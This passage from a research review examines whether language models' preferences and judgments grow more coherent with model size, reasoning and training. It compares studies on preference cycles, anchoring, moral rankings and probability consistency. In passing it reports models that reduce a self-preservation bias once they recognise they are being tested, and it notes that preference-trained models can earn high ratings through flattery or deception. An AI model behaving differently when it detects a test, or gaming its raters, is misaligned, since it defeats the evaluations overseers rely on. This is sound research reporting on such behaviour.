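| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size, and the smallest model with reasoning beat the largest one without it. Size had no steady effect, since Mini did best in both columns. When the largest model compared two versions of a statement directly, it chose the better one 99 percent of the time even without reasoning, so the failures don't come from an inability to tell which version is better.

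The reasoning comparison changed more than reasoning, because the prompt used with reasoning on also told the model to take its time, whereas the other prompt asked for only "A" or "B". The three sizes may also differ in more than size. Developers often train a small model on a larger one's answers (distillation), and Ajayi and colleagues suspect that this makes the small model more coherent. Training can matter more than size or reasoning. GLM-4.5, an open-weight model, passed on 79.5 percent of curves without reasoning, but a version trained only to predict text passed on 10.1 percent. Part of that gap is an artifact, because the researchers scored the second version from its token probabilities, which show dips too small to change a choice.

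### Size and preference cycles

The best-known evidence that coherence grows with size comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred, using 500 outcomes such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers. Preference cycles became much rarer as models grew, and the chance of one fell below 1 percent in the largest. Larger models also had stronger preferences.

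Stronger preferences reduce cycles even if the ranking stays the same. Suppose a model prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, each 60 percent of the time. Three independent choices then form a cycle with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 24 percent, about as often as coin flips would. If the model follows the same ranking 99 percent of the time, the probability is 1 percent. So a lower cycle rate in larger models may mean only that they are more decisive, not that they have replaced circular values with consistent ones.

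These models only had to say what they preferred, whereas *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made 20 models do the tasks they chose. In one experiment, each model chose which of two questions to answer, mostly taken from Quora, and then answered it. More capable models had fewer preference cycles (the correlation between capability and the chance of a cycle was −0.67) and stronger preferences.

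Part of this trend comes from models that tend to pick the option in a particular position. Because the researchers randomized the positions, a model that always picks the first option is effectively choosing at random. When they removed the models with a strong position bias, the correlation among the remaining 14 was −0.60. On a separate set of occupational tasks, it was only −0.25 among 13 models, which chance could easily explain. Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable for measuring how coherent a model is. But if capability mainly removes position bias, we can't infer that it would also remove conflicts between values.

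The 20 models also differed in whether they reasoned. The six least capable answered without reasoning, while the six most capable had reasoning either always on or turned on by the model as needed. The correlation therefore mixes the effect of a better model with the effect of more thinking. Since the ladder experiment found a large effect of reasoning and no steady effect of size, thinking time could account for much of the trend.

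A model whose choices contain few cycles may still lack a stable ranking. Chawla and colleagues tested whether models' choices satisfied strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as either. Every combination of model and data set violated this condition by more than sampling noise could explain. Such violations can occur even when the majority choices contain no cycles. The result rules out fixed scores with the same noise for every option. It is weaker evidence against Mazeika and colleagues' statistical model, which lets some outcomes have noisier scores than others and so allows some violations.

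### Rankings that averaging creates

Combining answers across presentation orders removes position bias, but it can also hide contradictions. Suppose a model sees three pairs of options in one order and chooses A over B 90 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent, and C over A 60 percent. With each pair reversed, it chooses B over A 60 percent of the time, C over B 60 percent, and A over C 90 percent. Its majority choices form a cycle in both orders. But averaging the two orders gives 65 percent each for A over B, B over C, and A over C, which looks like a consistent ranking.

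Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) found this problem in practice in *Do large language models rank moral values?* They asked five models which of two acts was morally worse, where each act violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty or fairness. The acts came in six levels of severity and they presented each pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 choices per model. Only 36 of the 60 sets fit a single ranking, and the model followed its ranking at least 90 percent of the time in only eight. When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models seemed to have a consistent ranking. For three of those four, that ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets.

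Reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. That is a serious inconsistency, because the order has no moral relevance. But the models' choices were far from random. They fit a ranking 60 percent of the time, whereas coin flips would do so only 0.24 percent of the time, because seven items have 5,040 possible rankings and 21 pairwise choices can come out in 2²¹ ways. Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off to read the probabilities of the first token, so their experiment didn't test whether thinking would make the rankings more stable.

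### Size and irrelevant details

Buchanan and Foster tested how models choose between investments, and included two sizes of model from each of three families, all without reasoning. One test checks for cycles in these choices, and another checks whether adding a clearly worse third option changes the odds between the original two. A perfect score on each test is 1.

| Family | Sizes | No cycles: smaller, larger | Unaffected by a bad option: smaller, larger |
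|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 and 70 billion parameters | 0.994, 1.000 | 0.920, 0.763 |
| Qwen3 | 8 and 14 billion parameters | 0.957, 0.983 | 0.644, 0.322 |
| GPT-4o | Mini and standard | 1.000, 1.000 | 0.586, 0.301 |

In all three families, the larger model had no more cycles than the smaller one but reacted more strongly to the irrelevant option. A researcher who tested only for cycles would conclude that size helps or does no harm, and one who tested only the effect of the irrelevant option would conclude that it hurts.

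The scoring may explain some of this. The second test uses the change in log odds, which depends on how strongly a model expresses its preferences. In Buchanan and Foster's estimates, the larger Llama model reacts about four times as strongly to a difference in value as the smaller one. If every influence on a model's choices becomes four times as strong, a change of 0.2 in the log odds becomes 0.8, and the score falls from 0.90 to 0.62, even though the model is no more distractible relative to its other preferences. The scoring can't be the whole explanation, because the standard GPT-4o scores lower than the Mini version although its estimated reaction to value is slightly weaker. Three pairs of models are also too few to establish a general rule.

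Some biases shrink as models get larger. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models on eight biases and collected over 2.8 million responses. They scored each model by the share of its responses that did not show the bias. In the Qwen2.5 family, the average score rose from 0.43 with half a billion parameters to 0.69 with 32 billion, but was no higher with 72 billion. The score for anchoring rose from 0.56 in the smallest model to 0.76 in the largest. The score for judging by resemblance, the shortcut that led people to ignore how many engineers were in the pool, barely changed, going from 0.43 to 0.41.

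These scores don't all measure incoherence. One question offers a choice between 100 coins for certain and a gamble with an 80 percent chance of winning 200 coins and a 20 percent chance of losing 50. Knipper and colleagues count the certain 100 coins as the biased answer because the gamble is worth 150 on average. But someone who dislikes risk can coherently take the 100 coins. A larger model that scores better on such questions may just be more willing to take risks.

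### Evidence that thinking longer helps

The ladder scores understate how well the models do on individual steps, because a curve with six steps fails if any step dips. If every step had the same, independent chance of dipping, a pass rate of 25.3 percent would imply a chance of about 20 percent per step, since 0.8⁶ is about 0.26. On this assumption, reasoning cut the chance of a dip from about 20 to 9 percent in GPT-5.4 Nano, from 10 to 5 percent in Mini, and from 14 to 9 percent in the largest model.

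Some of the improvement may come from flatter curves, which also pass the test. A model that chooses every version of a statement over its rival has a win rate of 100 percent at all seven steps, which is coherent but doesn't show that the model distinguished between the versions. When Ajayi and colleagues switched reasoning on, the share of curves with a statistically reliable trend fell by 9 to 12 percentage points in all three model sizes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate of any model (80.1 percent with reasoning), but only 58 percent of its curves had a reliable trend.

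Reasoning also helped models outside the GPT-5.4 family much less. It raised the pass rate by 4 points in Opus 4.6 and by 2 points in Nemotron 3 Super, and lowered it by 9 points in GLM-4.5. These three started above 70 percent, so they had less room to improve. With reasoning, the largest GPT-5.4 model improved from 56 to 90 percent on ladders about life and species but only from 7 to 10 percent on religion. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning brings out values a model already has and doesn't create consistency where there is none. The topic comparison supports this only weakly, because it used one ladder about religion and four about life and species.

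Reasoning has mostly helped in other experiments too. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models on the four axioms behind expected utility (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence). Across families and sizes, models obeyed the axioms more consistently with reasoning enabled. A small Qwen3 model that reasoned also switched sharply from choosing a sure payment to choosing a gamble at almost exactly the point where the gamble became worth more on average.

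The same model still strongly preferred a bet with a known 50 percent chance of winning to one with unknown odds. That preference can be coherent if the model assigns the unknown bet a less than 50 percent chance of winning, but not if it also avoids the unknown bet when the winning and losing outcomes are swapped, because the two chances must add up to 100 percent and can't both be below 50. Thinking also didn't stop the prompt from affecting the model's choices. When the researchers told it to feel fear, it almost never gambled, however favorable the odds.

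*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to varying the amount of thinking. It measures how far a model's judgment depends on the role the prompt gives it. GPT-OSS-20B showed almost half as much of this bias at its high reasoning setting as at its low one. However, longer reasoning sometimes led models to recognize that they were being tested, and their bias fell drastically when they did. The extra thinking may have removed a contradiction, or it may have helped the model work out what the tester wanted.

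Reasoning models were also less affected by anchoring in simulated price negotiations, according to *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025). When the researchers warned buyers that the seller would use an anchor, OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ both lost less to the tactic, and QwQ did so even without the warning. QwQ is based on Qwen2.5, so the experiment could compare the two. In Knipper and colleagues' results, QwQ-32B beat Qwen2.5-32B on all eight biases, with the largest gain on framing, where the same facts in different words lead to different choices. But a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model derived from Llama did no better on average than Llama 3.3 70B (0.738 against 0.740). Reasoning models have had extra training as well as extra time to think, so neither comparison isolates thinking time.

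### Why Kraishan found no improvement

Kraishan measured how bias changes with the amount of reasoning, using 30 short management scenarios, five for each of six biases. Each scenario appeared with and without a feature that should not affect the answer. Seven models from four families answered them in 12,350 calls, and those that reasoned had limits of up to 8,192 reasoning tokens. No model's bias fell reliably as it reasoned more. Averaged over the four families, the reasoning models' bias score was 0.031 higher than that of comparable models without reasoning, with an uncertainty range from 0.010 lower to 0.074 higher. A typical score without reasoning was around 0.25, so reasoning is unlikely to reduce bias by more than about 4 percent on average in this experiment.

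This is stronger evidence against a benefit than the missing trend is, because the amount of reasoning hardly varied. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens each model used.

| Token limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

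The service that passed on the requests had converted each token limit into an effort level, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 thinking tokens at all three limits above zero. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 reasoned even when the limit was zero. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 provides a reasonable test of different amounts of thinking, and its bias stayed flat between zero and about 600 tokens. We can't tell from this experiment what a model would do with 10,000 tokens.

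The ladder experiment also measures a different kind of failure from Kraishan's anchoring test. A curve can dip when the wording or order of the options decides a close comparison, and these effects can push the choice either way, whereas an anchor pulls answers in one direction. Suppose a model's answers on a seven-point scale average 4 without an anchor and 5 with one. Kraishan's score is the shift divided by the length of the scale, or 1/6. If longer thinking makes the answers less scattered around those averages, the score is still 1/6. But less scatter would reduce dips on a ladder, so a model could improve on Ajayi and colleagues' test without improving on Kraishan's.

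For some scenarios, better reasoning might raise Kraishan's bias score, which counts a shift in either direction as bias. Only anchoring shifted answers in the direction of human error. The largest average shift, on loss aversion, was in the opposite direction, and Kraishan points out that a chooser who simply maximized the expected payoff would produce it. If so, the two versions of those scenarios are not equivalent, and a shift between them need not be an error. Tak and colleagues found that thinking moves models towards maximizing the expected payoff, which would look like increasing bias on these scenarios.

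Anchoring does not have this problem, and it remained at the highest levels of reasoning in the experiment. The average shift was 0.163 of the scale. The instruction to restate every number before answering reduced the shift by only 0.015, or about 9 percent, and this reduction narrowly missed statistical significance.

Longer reasoning can also lead a model away from a correct answer, and the model may not detect the error. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) describes cases in which Qwen3-8B was confident of one answer partway through its reasoning and gave another at the end. When the researchers showed the model both answers without saying which was which, it chose the later one in more than 95 percent of cases, and it rarely chose the earlier one even when that was right. Experimenters therefore need to score the answers themselves instead of asking the model to choose between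 them.

### Preferences that models don't act on

A model can also choose consistently between outcomes but ignore those preferences when doing a task. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4 percent of the choices not used in the fitting. Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. They promised in the prompt that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged pairs of finished pieces without seeing the promise.

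The work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The preferred outcome did not reliably improve the work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The models could have done better, because telling them how important it was to perform well reliably improved quality in 25 of the 28 combinations.

This gap could arise even if the models' stated preferences are coherent. A model may not believe the promise, or may treat good work as something it owes the user whatever the reward. What the work would fund did make some difference, since the models did worse work when the outcome was harmful. But that may reflect training against helping with harm rather than a weighing of outcomes by their utilities. Still, the result shows that a consistent ranking in a questionnaire is poor evidence of what a model will work for.

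Wang and colleagues avoid part of this problem because their models had to do the version of a task they chose, whereas in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment the utilities did not affect how well the models did the task. Many of Wang and colleagues' models chose the short version more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative.

### An experiment that could settle the conflict

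The table compares what the main experiments varied and measured.

| Study | What varied | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Size and capability | Preference cycles | Below 1% in the largest models |
| Wang and colleagues | Capability, mixed with reasoning | Cycles among tasks that models had to do | Fewer in abler models; weaker trend without strongly position-biased models |
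| Buchanan and Foster | Size, without reasoning | Cycles, and the effect of a bad third option | No more cycles in larger models, but a larger effect of the bad option |
| Knipper and colleagues | Size | Share of answers without a bias | Rises up to about 32 billion parameters, but not for every bias |
| Ajayi and colleagues | Size and reasoning separately | Curves that never fall | No steady gain with size; reasoning adds 17 to 33 points in GPT-5.4, with mixed results elsewhere |
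| Tak and colleagues | Reasoning | Compliance with the expected utility axioms | Higher with reasoning |
| Kraishan | Reasoning, over a narrow range | Shift caused by an irrelevant feature | No reliable fall |
| Wasson and colleagues | Order of presentation, without reasoning | Fit to a single moral ranking | 36 of 60 sets fit; order changes 26 of 30 comparisons |
| Zhou and Ackerman | Outcome promised for good work | Quality of the work | No reliable effect |

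These experiments used models from before Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the same tests on those models might give different results.

A better experiment would give every model the same ladders, anchoring questions and sets of three options. It would use models of at least three sizes that one developer had trained on the same data in the same way, without distillation. Each model would answer with several amounts of reasoning, from none to perhaps 16,000 tokens. The experimenters would record how many tokens the model actually used, since the token limit doesn't reliably show this. To control the amount of reasoning, they could stop it at a randomly chosen point and make the model answer. The wording of the prompt would otherwise stay the same.

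The experimenters would show each pair of options in both orders and report the results for each order before averaging them. They would separately report how much the answers vary and how far an irrelevant feature shifts them on average. They would leave out any scenario in which a coherent chooser could have a reason to answer the two versions differently. Some questions should look like ordinary requests, to check whether reasoning helps only when a model recognizes a test.

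Kraishan's results suggest how many questions this would take. Restating the anchor reduced anchoring on all five questions, by 0.004 to 0.036 of the scale. If other questions vary about as much, about ten would probably be enough to confirm an average effect of 0.015. The difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models varied much more across scenarios, so confirming a difference as small as the one observed would take more than 100.

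If longer reasoning reduced both the dips and the anchoring, Kraishan's models probably reasoned too briefly to benefit. If it reduced the dips but not the anchoring, both studies' findings would be correct for what they measured, and anchoring would need some other remedy. An error that shrank only in larger models would suggest that the smaller ones lacked a fact or method, or did too little computation per token. An error that persisted with both longer reasoning and larger models would probably come from what the models learned in training.

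## How to tell copied human incoherence from an AI's own

Extra computation may have very different effects on inconsistency that a model learned from people and inconsistency that comes from the model's own limits. Suppose 70 percent of the texts that answer a certain puzzle give the same wrong answer. Training a language model to predict text pushes it to give that answer a probability of 70 percent. A small model that doesn't recognize the puzzle might give each of two answers half the time. A larger model learns the 70 percent figure, and if the software always picks the most likely answer, the model is wrong every time. This is inherited incoherence, meaning inconsistency that a model has learned from inconsistent human text or ratings, and a better imitator may copy it more faithfully.

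A model that imitates people better may also be better at working out which people to imitate. If textbooks nearly always solve the puzzle correctly and the prompt reads like a textbook, the best prediction is the correct answer. So copied errors don't necessarily grow with model size, though they may not shrink either.

Older models show both trends. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put classic questions to four families of models from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 3. In one pair of questions, most people who have just received $1,000 prefer another $500 for certain to a coin flip for $1,000. Most people who have just received $2,000 prefer a coin flip that could lose them $1,000 to a certain loss of $500. Both choices are between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, so the typical answers contradict each other. On six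 questions about preferences, Claude 2 gave the typical human answer once, the small Claude 3 Haiku three times and the large Claude 3 Opus four times. On ten questions about beliefs, Gemini 1.0 Pro gave two correct answers, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash five and the large Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten.

Perhaps larger models learn the correct answer where human text contains one and copy people's tastes where it doesn't. But six questions is a small sample, and the newer models were also trained differently. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human ratings made the preferences more human-like.

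### Whether the error runs the human way

A copied bias should push answers in the direction people err. Kraishan found this for only one of six biases, anchoring. A match on one bias is weak evidence, because an unrelated error would match the human direction about half the time. Detecting any direction also requires a neutral version of the question. Knipper and colleagues report that their models gave the biased answer in 17.8 to 57.3 percent of cases, but a model that chose randomly between two options would do so 50 percent of the time.

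Famous questions are especially misleading. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested Jev, a model built for fast, structured decisions. They asked whether it was more probable that a person has a certain job, or that the person has the job and also belongs to an activist group. Jev chose correctly in all 500 responses to the well-known version of this problem, but in all 500 responses to a rewritten version it chose the job and the group together, which can't be more probable than the job alone. Across 30 problems of this kind, it was wrong 54 percent of the time.

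Human writing contains both the conjunction fallacy and decades of psychologists' explanations of it, so a model can copy the explanation for the famous example without learning the rule. A model can also copy a human error on a famous example without having the general tendency behind it. In a well-known choice between a certain outcome and a gamble, describing the outcomes as losses raised the probability Jev gave to the gamble by 34 points, moving it in the direction seen in people. In a rewritten scenario, the same change lowered it by 11 points. Jev may have learned how people respond to the famous scenario instead of a general human attitude to losses. The direction of an error therefore helps distinguish copied incoherence from a model's own mainly on new questions that people have also answered.

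Recent models commit the conjunction fallacy less often than people do. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, cites a study that found it in 18.8 percent of GPT-5's judgments and 58.5 percent of people's. *OptimismBench* (2026) found it on at most 10 percent of items in five models, including Claude Opus 4.6. But the same five models more often broke a less famous rule, that a probability should keep moving in one direction as a dose increases. Their probabilities reversed direction 28 to 33 percent of the time. Without human answers to the same items, we can't tell whether the models copied this error from people or made it on their own.

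### When the error appears in training

Developers build a language model in stages. Pretraining on a huge amount of text produces a base model, which only continues the text it is given. Instruction tuning then trains it on examples of requests and good responses. Many developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. An error that first appears after one of these stages presumably comes partly from that stage.

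*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared base models with tuned versions. One test measured the certainty effect, the switch people make in the raffle example, using prizes such as $3,000 and $4,000. The score is the share of choices for the $3,000 when it is certain minus the share when both options are risky, so someone who picks it 90 percent of the time in the first case and 70 percent in the second scores 0.20. The base version of GPT-3 scored 0.00, a version with instruction tuning scored 0.24, and one also trained with human feedback scored 0.67. In Mistral, a smaller open model, instruction tuning raised the score from 0.03 to 0.29.

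A score of zero doesn't mean that the base model was coherent, so we can't conclude that tuning taught the models to be incoherent. In another of the tests, base GPT-3 almost always picked the last option, whatever it was. A model that did this in the raffle test would pick the $3,000 half the time in both cases and score zero. When Itzhak and colleagues first showed base Mistral a few unrelated choices, such as one between a white and a black shirt, its score rose from 0.03 to 0.31. So it apparently had the bias already, and the examples only made clear that the task was to choose.

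Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) later separated the effects of pretraining and instruction tuning more directly in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own instruction data and on each other's, three times for each combination. They then measured 32 biases in every resulting model and used a silhouette score to compare ways of grouping the models. The score is 1 when groups are perfectly separate and near 0 when they overlap. It was 0.104 when models were grouped by pretraining, 0.028 when grouped by instruction data, and 0.014 when grouped at random. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned.

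Pretraining clearly mattered more than instruction data here, although a score of 0.104 means that the groups still overlapped a lot. This doesn't by itself show that the models copied these biases from people. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as in training text. More importantly, some of their biases run in opposite directions. On the certainty effect, the original tuned version of OLMo scored −0.13 and T5's scored 0.17. When the models judged whether a valid argument was valid, a believable conclusion swayed T5 in the human direction (0.50) and OLMo in the opposite direction (−0.32). Both learned from human text, so at least one acquired something in pretraining that wasn't a copy of the usual human bias.

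To settle whether a model copied a bias from human text, researchers would have to pretrain the same architecture twice, once with examples of that bias removed from the text. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining on different texts too expensive.

### Errors that people don't share

If people don't make an error, the model can't have copied it from them. The clearest cases of such errors involve features of the text unrelated to its meaning, such as an option's position or how common a sequence of words is.

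The order of options also influences people, so a model's order effects may be copied from them. In one of Imperatrice and colleagues' tests, Jev chose between a program that eliminated one risk and a program that prevented more harm overall. It chose the more effective program 99.6 percent of the time when that program came second, and 65.6 percent when it came first. To count this as the model's own error, we would want to know that people shift less or in the other direction. Base GPT-3's tendency to nearly always choose the last option is a safer example of a model's own error. Buchanan and Foster found that larger models react more strongly to a bad third option, but this case is less clear because adding an inferior option also shifts people's choices.

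The frequency of strings provides better evidence. Thomas McCoy and colleagues predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that a model trained to predict text would do better when the correct answer is likely text, even in tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. One such task is decoding a shift cipher, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The decoding rule is the same whatever the message says. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, and 13 percent when it was an unlikely sequence of words.

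Bayes' rule explains why this might happen. Suppose the coded letters favor the correct word over a similar one by 20 to 1, but the similar word is 100 times as common in text. A model that combines the two will favor the similar word by 5 to 1. If it works through the cipher letter by letter and the evidence for the correct word rises to 1,000 to 1, it will favor the correct word by 10 to 1. This error comes from the way the model learned, and more reasoning should reduce it.

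OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, only partly fits this prediction. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that it often did better than earlier models. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 percent for the least likely messages to 92 percent for the most likely, and it used more reasoning tokens on the unlikely ones. A related weakness, doing worse on rare tasks than common ones, had shrunk more. With likely messages, o1 did about as well when letters moved 12 places, which is rare in Internet text, as when they moved 13, which is common, but a gap reappeared with less likely messages.

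There is less evidence from newer models. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested reasoning and non-reasoning models on the cipher with prompts that spelled out a strategy. The prompts helped most on the less common shifts, possibly because they explained what to do when a letter runs past the end of the alphabet. Errors on those shifts may come more from a missing method than from too little reasoning.

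*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes a way to isolate a model's own leanings. The researchers ask the model which alphabet shift produced a string of random letters. The string hides no message, so all 26 answers are equally plausible, and any answer the model consistently favors reflects what it expected before seeing the string.

### Several rankings in one model

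Some incoherence might come from copying many people at once. A model learns from millions of authors with conflicting values, and its answers could follow one set of values on one occasion and another on the next. Chawla and colleagues call this idea the "parliament of thoughts". The advisor who ranked the meeting places differently on different days had preferences that shifted in this way.

Chawla and colleagues had seven open models compare every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks. Two tasks, choosing the funnier joke and choosing which person a runaway car should hit, depended on taste or values. The other two, choosing the city with more people and the isotope (a variety of a chemical element) with the longer half-life, had correct answers. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, with four wordings of the instructions and random letters as labels.

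Their finding that a single noisy ranking can't explain the choices held up when they fixed the order and wording. In one example, GPT-OSS-20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. The typical shortfall from strong stochastic transitivity, beyond what noise would produce, ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas. Both shortfalls were statistically significant, but only the one for OLMo is large enough to matter.

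Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model with up to five rankings. For each answer, it picks ranking $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, then flips a coin with probability $\alpha_k$ and otherwise follows that ranking's scores $\theta$ in the Bradley–Terry way. The probability of choosing $i$ over $j$ is

$$p_{ij} = \sum_k \pi_k \left[ \frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{e^{\theta_{ik}}}{e^{\theta_{ik}} + e^{\theta_{jk}}} \right]$$

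They counted the rankings with a measure that gives less weight to rare ones, $\exp(-\sum_k \pi_k \ln \pi_k)$, where $\pi_k$ is the weight of ranking $k$. Two equally common rankings count as 2. People's choices in the car dilemmas fitted three rankings with weights of 59, 26 and 15 percent, which count as about 2.6.

| Model | Car dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
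| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0* |

*The fitting procedure did not settle properly on these four results.

To check that the extra rankings weren't just fitting noise, Chawla and colleagues left out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most cases, several rankings predicted the missing choices at least as well as one. The gains were largest for the car dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. So the estimate of 4.9 rankings for OLMo on city populations deserves little trust. In simulations, the method was also less reliable with five rankings than with four or fewer.

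If models held the values of many authors, their rankings in the car dilemmas should resemble human ones. Gemma 4's single ranking, which protects children and pregnant women, resembles the most common human ranking, with a correlation of 0.68. Gemma 4 does not show the second human ranking, which favors doctors and executives. Gemma 3's two main rankings match neither human ranking.

The factual tasks fit this idea less well. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks Denver third among the 50 cities, nearly level with New York, in two rankings that together account for 41 percent of its choices. In its most common ranking, Denver is 41st. Presumably no large group of writers believes that Denver is almost as big as New York. Chawla and colleagues attribute such results to persistent confusion about particular items and use the parliament explanation only for questions of value. But the same pattern in the choices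 then has two possible causes, so finding several rankings doesn't show that a model copied them from people. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that noise affecting related items together could look like several rankings.

A more direct test is to check whether models' choices satisfy the triangle inequality, under which the probability of choosing A over C can't exceed the probability of choosing A over B plus the probability of choosing B over C. Any mixture of rankings satisfies it, even if some answers are coin flips. If models often violate it, a mixture of rankings can't fully explain their incoherence.

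Whether more computation would remove an incoherence depends on its cause. A model that is confused about Denver's size could work it out or look it up, but a model with two sets of values could reason perfectly within each and still contradict itself. The two highest counts in the car dilemmas came from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, which both reason before answering, so reasoning evidently doesn't ensure that a model settles on one ranking.

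### Human noise in probability judgments

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, looked for a more specific human pattern. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2 for the probabilities of weather and political events, then combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as P(rain) + P(cold) − P(both) − P(either).

The Bayesian sampler, which pulls every estimate towards one half, predicts which sums will differ from zero. Suppose it turns a belief of $P$ into an average answer of $0.8P + 0.1$. In the example, the two extra 0.1s from the added terms cancel the two from the subtracted terms, so the sum is still zero. A sum with one more added term than subtracted terms is 0.1, and one with two more is 0.2. People's judgments follow this pattern, and so did those of all four models. The models' repeated answers also varied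 most when their average was near one half, as people's do.

These similarities are weaker evidence than they look. Zhu and Griffiths point out that someone who answered 50 percent to everything would produce the same pattern, with sums of 0, 0.5 and 1. The models' results also can't distinguish the Bayesian sampler from the rival theory that people misread their samples. Answers between 0 and 1 can't vary much if their average is close to 0 or 1, so some of the similarity in variation is automatic. A model could produce the whole pattern by copying numbers that people had already hedged, or by hedging for unrelated reasons.

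The larger model in each family came closer to zero on these sums, which favors the second explanation. If the errors came from imitating human hedging, a larger model should imitate it better, so its error should approach the human level and stay there. But a larger model may also have learned more of the probability rules that people write about, so this evidence isn't decisive.

Newer models' answers look less human. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) compared reasoning models with people on 210 everyday inferences, and the models matched neither the distribution nor the variation of people's answers.

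*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven recent models with a different rule. If a news source has a 70 percent chance of being careful, and its claim is 90 percent likely to be true when the source is careful and 50 percent likely when it isn't, the claim's overall probability must be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78 percent. Potash asked the models for each of these probabilities separately, then measured the gap between their direct answer for the overall probability and the value calculated from their other answers. The average gap was less than two percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

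Potash also reworded some questions to separate random variation from lasting contradictions. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equal average gaps, but most of GLM's came from variation between wordings, which averaging would reduce, while Gemini's contradictions largely persisted across wordings. These contradictions differed from question to question, and the models' small overall leanings ran in different directions. On questions about whether several claims were all true, Claude Haiku 5.5's direct answers tended to be higher than the calculated ones, as in the conjunction fallacy, and Gemini's tended to be lower. If the models had all copied one human habit, their leanings should run in the same direction.

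Longer reasoning was not associated with smaller gaps, either across models or across wordings of the same question. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro used 16,900. Potash didn't vary the amount of reasoning experimentally, so these results don't rule out a benefit from longer reasoning.

### Training on answers that a program can check

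Developers now train many models on tasks where a program checks the result, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026) contrasts this with training on human preferences, where a person or, more often, a small network that predicts people's preferences rates the output, and a model can get high ratings through flattery or deception. The checking program has no human habits to pass on, so this training should affect some errors differently from others.

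| Error | Example | Expected effect of training on checkable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Copied, with a checkable answer | Saying that the ball costs 10 shillings | Shrinks, because the wrong answer earns nothing |
| Copied, with no correct answer | Switching gambles in the raffle example | Little direct effect |
| The model's own, with a checkable answer | Misdecoding unlikely messages | Shrinks |
| The model's own, with no correct answer | Choosing a joke by its position | Shrinks only if the model carries over the habit of ignoring position |

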